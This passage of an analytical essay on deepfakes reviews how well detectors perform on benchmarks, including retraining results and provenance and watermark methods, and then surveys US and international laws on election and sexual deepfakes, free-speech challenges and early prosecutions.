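The internet clips were the most important part of Facebook's test, and a later test used only such material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on items that people submitted during 2024 to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers. It also includes posts on X that the site's volunteer fact-checkers had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It is probably harder to classify than a random sample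 of fakes and genuine recordings, because each item had already puzzled or worried someone.

A team of seven labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading professional fact-checks and looking for signs such as lips out of sync with the voice. They excluded any items they could not settle. A skilled impersonator can sound much like a cloned voice, so where sources did not help, the team labelled a recording fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this rule favours commercial audio detectors.

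Researchers tested nine freely available detectors, then retrained each on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUC at each stage.

| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
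| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The average fall was about 41% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Retraining raised the video AUC by about 27% on average. Chandra and colleagues give 50% for the fall in video and 57.6% for the gain, but neither figure matches their tables. Audio detection recovered almost completely. Image detection improved least, probably because there were so few images to train on, and UFD ended up classifying every image as fake.

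The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. The best accuracy was 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The retrained GenConViT reached 75% on video and the retrained P3 reached 86% on audio, which suggests that much of the commercial models' advantage may come from better training data.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would score at least 90%, but they inferred this from a second look at a tenth of the items rather than measuring it. In that check, the team's leader disagreed with the original label in 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Two colleagues trained in the same way can agree and both be wrong, and the team had already removed the items it could not classify. The estimate is a reasonable target for software, but weak evidence that people outperform it.

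Retraining did not fix every weakness. Two of the video detectors had been 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, and retraining cut that gap to 5.4%. But the gap was still 35.5% after retraining for clips in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body and left the faces alone, because most video detectors are built on the assumption that the fake part is a face. Background music, which anyone can add, reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

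### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Richings and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, measured how well a detector aged under much more controlled conditions. They used DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to a webcam that its makers update as new generators appear. The first version came out in August 2024 and the second in April 2025. The detector combined a standard image network, which examined single frames, with a smaller network that followed the frames in order.

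Trained and tested on version 1.1, the detector had an AUC of 0.997 and caught 99% of the fakes. On version 2.0, its AUC fell to 0.902 and it caught 64%. About half of the new fakes were talking avatars made from one picture, a type missing from version 1.1, so the detector faced both better generators and an unfamiliar kind of fake.

The AUC fell much less than the catch rate. The old detector still tended to score fakes above genuine clips, but it scored many fakes below its alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these but also cause more false alarms.

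When the team trained the same design on version 2.0, the AUC rose to 0.998, but this required recent fakes of a fair number of people. With about 100 individuals or more, starting from a general image network worked better than starting from the old deepfake detector, because the detector's training on earlier fakes had become a handicap. With far fewer individuals, the old detector was the better starting point.

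These near-perfect scores come from webcam videos whose fakes all had known makers. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined whether good scores on such tests reflect any special skill at finding fakes. They took V-JEPA 2, a model trained to represent ordinary video, and added a linear classifier without changing the model itself. The classifier only multiplies the model's output numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. They fitted the weights using genuine videos and fakes from a single generator.

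On a collection of wholly AI-generated video from 31 generators, this simple classifier had an average AUC of 0.885, while the best specialised detector had 0.898. On a collection of manipulated faces, a similar classifier built on an image model scored 0.797, behind the best specialised detector at 0.830 but ahead of the seven others listed. Because the scores are so close, a high score on these collections is poor evidence that specialised detectors have learned anything special, though it doesn't prove that they haven't.

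The averages also hide large differences between generators. The video classifier's AUC was 1.00 for the generator it had trained on and 0.63 for Wan, a video generator. Fakes were generally easier to detect when the underlying model represented them as closer to the training fakes than to genuine video. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark of similar generators but poorly on new ones that differ from them.

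### Detectors on sale in 2026

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared 36 current detectors in July 2026, running each once on 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The five commercial services had a median AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for seven general-purpose AI models that can read images and 0.57 for 24 open-source detectors.

The services' default thresholds were often badly chosen. Hive had an AUC of 0.90, but at its default threshold it caught only 30% of the fakes, with no false alarms. The language model GLM-5.2 called all 21 genuine photographs fake, yet its accuracy was 71% because most of the images were fake. The best service, Neural Defend, missed one fake among those it judged and wrongly flagged three genuine photographs. Twenty-one photographs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, but a rate anywhere near one in seven would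 make a detector useless for scanning a whole platform.

Miyachi and Uys make the fullest case that frequent retraining can keep a detector useful. They work for BitMind, which sells the detector they tested. The detector draws on a continuous competition in which some participants earn rewards for making fakes that fool the current detectors, and others for building detectors that catch those fakes. BitMind builds each new version of its detector from the winning entries and the accumulated fakes.

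On a fixed test of recent video, including clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the detector's November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.864. The January and April versions reached 0.904 and 0.936, but they had trained on other clips from the same generators. The result therefore shows how quickly retraining improves detection of known generators, not how well the detector handles new ones. A better test of performance on new material used fakes that participants made more than two months after the April version was finished. That version caught 80% of the videos and 92% of the images, but the test included no genuine material, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms.

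On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the April version had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial model that Chandra and colleagues tested. Miyachi and Uys also report that it catches 24% of the fakes when only 1% of genuine clips may be wrongly flagged. At that setting, with 100 genuine clips for every fake, about one in five of the clips flagged would actually be fake.

Each generation of detectors has done badly on fakes unlike those it trained on, but retraining has repeatedly restored much of the loss. The record can therefore be read as a series of failures or as a problem of upkeep, and which reading matters depends on the user. A large platform can gather new fakes every week, retrain and adjust its thresholds. A reporter with one clip from an unknown generator cannot tell whether the detector was trained on anything similar, and a score of 90% on last year's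 collection does not help. The upkeep argument is also weaker for video than for audio, because even the current, regularly retrained detector misses three quarters of the 2024 video fakes when false alarms must be rare.

### Provenance records and watermarks

All these detectors depend on fakes containing some trace a machine can learn. Richings and colleagues consider this the most serious limitation of their own work, because better generators may leave no trace. The alternative is to attach evidence to a file when someone makes it.

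A provenance record is a signed note of where a file came from and how it was edited. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In outline, a camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, writes it into the record with details such as the device and time, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If someone later changes the picture without signing a new entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the record.

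A provenance record is easily lost because it is stored alongside the picture. Screenshots don't include it, and some websites strip it from uploads. A missing record therefore proves nothing, especially while most genuine photographs have none. A valid record shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since, but a camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a screen displaying a fake.

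A watermark puts the evidence into the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes many tiny changes to a generator's output that together form a pattern too faint for people to notice. A matching program looks for the pattern. Because the pattern is spread through the content, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression that would destroy a provenance record.

A watermark works only if the generator's developers add it, and Deshmukh and colleagues stress that both methods depend on voluntary adoption, except where the law requires labels. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Richings and colleagues also expect attackers to train networks that remove or imitate watermarks. Imitation may be the more troublesome threat, because a politician could cite a forged watermark on a genuine video as apparent technical proof that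 the video was fake.

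## Deepfake laws, from the first US state acts to 2026

The first American laws against deepfakes date from 2019. Virginia already banned sharing nude images to coerce, harass or intimidate the person shown, and from 1 July it extended the ban to fakes. Texas's law, in force from September, covered only elections. It made it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. In October, California passed a law letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and another restricting deceptive video and audio of candidates in the 60 days before an election.

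Laws on election deepfakes and laws on sexual deepfakes address different wrongs. An election deepfake harms by deceiving voters, so a clear label can prevent most of the harm. A label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because that harm does not depend on deception. Election deepfakes are also much closer to political satire, which American courts protect strongly.

Legislators have found it far easier to agree on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. By August 2026 every state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). On 31 July 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar failed to get two election bills through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The first, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S.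 2770* (2024), targeted the most deceptive election deepfakes. The second, recorded in its *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), would have required disclaimers on political adverts substantially generated by AI. Klobuchar said changing someone's hair colour would not trigger the requirement.

### The Take It Down Act and two unfinished bills

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the main federal law on sexual deepfakes. The House had passed it a week before MrDeepFakes closed.

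Its criminal provisions cover people who publish intimate images, real or fake, or threaten to. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, publishing a fake of an adult is a crime if the picture appears to show an identifiable person in a sexually explicit way, without that person's consent, and is not a matter of public concern. The person who posted it must also have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

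The other part, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, applies to platforms. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal, and to take down an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes the standard for copies as "reasonable efforts", so a platform must look for them but is not automatically liable for one it misses.

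The Act does not give victims a right to sue the person who made the image, but the DEFIANCE Act would. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026 and reached the House the same day, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. As of 2 December, the House had still not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a tracker that draws on Congress's records. By the tracker's summary, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it. The person sued must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored the question. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

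Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a House vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass the DEFIANCE Act before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again, according to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

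The NO FAKES Act is broader because it covers any realistic computer-made replica of a person's voice or appearance, sexual or not. The version introduced in May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), treats control over such replicas as a property right. A living person could license the right for up to ten years at a time but not sell it outright. Heirs would hold it for ten years after the person's death and could renew it, up to a limit of 70 years, if they kept using the likeness in public.

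The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June and reported an amended version six days later. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, some senators had free-speech concerns but thought they could settle them before a full vote. Some of Senator Ted Cruz's concerns remained unsettled, and on 30 September he alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

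### Making, requesting, sharing, possessing

Most countries began by punishing people who share sexual deepfakes. A smaller but growing number also punish people who make or request them. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) compared these laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, which was considering its own offence. The table gives the main offences involving adults.

| Place | Act punished | Maximum prison term |
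|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making or requesting without consent | Magistrates' courts only |
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| South Korea | Buying, possessing, saving or viewing | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting, by someone who also made or altered the image | 7 years |
| Canada | Distributing, and some threats to distribute | 10 years |
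| Ireland | Distributing or threatening to, with intent to harm or recklessness about harm | 7 years |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Distributing | 2 years |
| US (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Florida | Making or requesting; possessing with intent to promote maliciously | 5 years |
| Texas | Making or distributing | 1 year |

Maximum prison terms are a poor guide to how strict a country's law is. Canada's ten-year maximum applies to distribution, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps the image private. South Korea's law is the broadest, since it also covers people who only watch. Australia's federal law treats making the image as an aggravating factor in transmitting it, but Victoria and New South Wales punish making it as a separate crime, with up to three years in prison.

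European Union countries have until June 2027 to meet a common minimum standard, which covers sharing and threats to share. Denmark's approach is closer to the NO FAKES Act. Its amendments to copyright rules would give people more control over deepfakes of their faces and voices. Bailie notes that people still disagree about whether these protections belong in copyright law.

### Why consent is easier to prove than intent

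The British government first announced an offence of creating intimate deepfakes in April 2024. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the maker intended to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. The bill containing the offence lapsed with the general election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead makes it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create an intimate image of another person, or ask for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented.

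The change matters most when the maker keeps the picture secret. He can plausibly say that he never meant to distress the woman in it, since he never meant her to find out. He may say that he made it for his own pleasure or as a joke, and a prosecutor may have no evidence to disprove this. Consent is a simpler question because the woman can testify that she gave none, the file and the app's records can show who made the picture, and any belief that she had agreed must be reasonable.

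Suppose a man copies a colleague's photo from her social media page, uses an app to turn it into a fake nude, and keeps the result on his phone without showing it to anyone.

In England and Wales, making an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent is a crime, whatever the motive, unless the maker reasonably believed the person had consented. Asking someone else to make one, such as a stranger on a request board, is also an offence. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes without a jury, can hear these cases.

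In South Korea, making a sexual deepfake carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison. In 2024, legislators removed the requirement that the maker intend to distribute it. Saving or viewing a sexual deepfake is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of three years, even if someone else made it.

He has committed no crime under the Take It Down Act, because he has neither published the picture nor threatened to. His colleague finding it on his phone and being badly distressed would not change that. Telling her that he will post it would be a threat. If he does post it, her distress can satisfy the Act's harm requirement even if he claims he meant no harm. Until he threatens to post it or does so, the outcome depends on state law. Florida could imprison him for up to five years and Texas for up to one. According to Semblen's summary, the DEFIANCE Act would let his colleague sue him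 for making the picture, even if he had shown it to nobody.

A serious argument for the American position is that the law usually leaves private fantasy alone. A man who draws his colleague naked from imagination, for example, commits no crime. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, and a defendant charged with private creation would probably rely on that ruling.

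But a realistic file differs from a drawing, because anyone who steals the phone it is stored on or guesses the password can spread the picture within minutes, and the woman cannot get it back. She bears that risk without agreeing to it or even knowing about it. This seems a good enough reason to make creation an offence, though it better supports trying the offence in a lower court, as England does, than imposing seven years in prison.

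### The EU's labels and bans on the tools

The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure. Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate synthetic media to mark the output so that software can recognise it. A business or public body that uses such a system to make a deepfake must also tell the audience that the content is artificial. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

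The duty to tell the audience does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the man in the example above would be exempt. Like the election laws of 2019, the rule is a remedy for deception.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, thinks the EU law addresses the wrong problem. In an August 2026 article, *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick argues that the feared wave of deception never came, and that people will instead use the marks to accuse others of using AI at all. Anthropic responded to the law by watermarking text worldwide, including text that its model had only edited, which the EU's code of practice does not require. Masnick's argument about political deception is fairly strong, but the claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" makes sense only if one leaves out sexual deepfakes.

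Legislators have also begun to target the tools. An amendment to the AI Act bans nudification apps, starting in December 2026 according to Tech Jack Solutions. If that date held, the ban is too new to have had any visible effect.

Minnesota passed its own ban, and Grok's maker, xAI, sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) sided with the company on the law but on little else. In it, Masnick writes that people should shun nudification apps and their users, but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". A general image model can make a nude of a real person as well as millions of harmless pictures, so a ban that covers Grok may also restrict lawful images. A ban limited to specialised apps would be easier to defend, but would not cover Grok, which made the problem front-page news.

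The NO FAKES Act is narrower, and may now be too narrow. The May text makes suppliers liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas "of a specifically identified individual". That wording fits a model trained to imitate one singer, but a nudification app works on any woman whose photo the user supplies, so its makers could argue that they did not design it to replicate a particular person.

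### Free speech and platform immunity

California's later election laws show that such rules can fail in court. In 2024 the state barred people from distributing materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote, and in some cases for 60 days after it. Satire was allowed if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

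A companion law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez also struck it down that August, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that states cannot override. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Congress can require platforms to remove content despite Section 230, as it did in the Take It Down Act. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, may also avoid Section 230 because it calls a person's likeness property, and Section 230 does not limit intellectual-property law. The bill would protect platforms from liability if they promptly remove a replica after notice and then block matching uploads, an arrangement similar to the one copyright law already offers them.

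Opponents of the election laws argue that the best answer to a false video is to expose it, and that officials should not decide what counts as deceptive during a campaign in which they may be candidates. Supporters reply that a fake released the night before a vote leaves no time to expose it. This is a good reason for a short ban just before polling day, as in the Texas law, but a weak one for a ban lasting four months.

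Sexual deepfakes are easier to regulate, though the legal case for doing so has weaknesses. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely on privacy grounds, but a fake nude reveals nothing private about the woman's body. The stronger argument is that it uses her identity to make a sexual spectacle of her, which damages her work and relationships. Laws against fakes will probably have to rest on that injury, which may be why the Take It Down Act has a harm requirement.

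Free-speech groups worry more about the removal duty than about the criminal offence. A platform that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a large fine, but the Act protects one that removes a lawful picture in good faith. It also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. With 48 hours to decide, a company will often find it cheaper to delete a picture than to check whether it is lawful.

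Satire can fall under these rules. A 2025 episode of *South Park* contained a realistic deepfake of a naked Donald Trump, which is plainly political comment. The exception for matters of public concern would help its makers in a criminal case, but the removal rules have no such exception. The NO FAKES text generally protects news, satire and parody, but not when the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

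The reply is that slow removal also harms people. The fakes of Taylor Swift reached a huge audience before X acted, and a slower process that heard both sides would protect almost nobody from that. A right to appeal after removal would answer much of the objection without lengthening the deadline. The DEFIANCE Act avoids the problem by targeting the people who make and share the images. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group cited by Semblen, supports it for this reason. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024 because she feared a flood of lawsuits against platforms that were trying to remove deepfakes.

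### Prosecutions, seizures and warning letters

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women over about six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. He sent one woman's colleagues a fake video of her having sex with her father, and threatened to release images of other women unless their mothers sent him nude photos of themselves. He also made sexual images of boys from his community.

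In September Strahler received 15 years in prison, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. His sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a deepfake alone, because the Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The case still shows what the federal law adds, since Ballotpedia lists Ohio as one of two states with no law on sexual deepfakes.

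More federal cases followed. By July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) had described a "flurry" of prosecutions under the Act, some of which it said raised serious questions.

In June 2026 US authorities seized two web addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, in the first such seizure under the Act. The site had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state and journalists. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. Closing the site did not remove copies that visitors had already saved.

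As far as is publicly known, the FTC has relied mainly on warnings. Before the removal duty began, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. Later in May the agency sent warnings to 12 nudification sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). It told each site that it appeared to be a covered platform and had not met the removal requirements. These requirements address nudification services only indirectly, because a site could create an efficient removal process and still make fake nudes for its customers. In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

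There is little public evidence yet of how many pictures platforms have removed under the duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of posting ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply.

Many offenders will remain out of the law's reach. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. Strahler gave the police many leads by telephoning his victims, leaving voicemails and writing to their families. A stranger who posts one picture from an anonymous account leaves far fewer, and a right to sue is of little use to a woman who cannot identify him. A man who shows his picture to nobody may be the hardest to catch, even under the strictest laws, because his victim is the only person with a reason to report him and does not know the picture exists.
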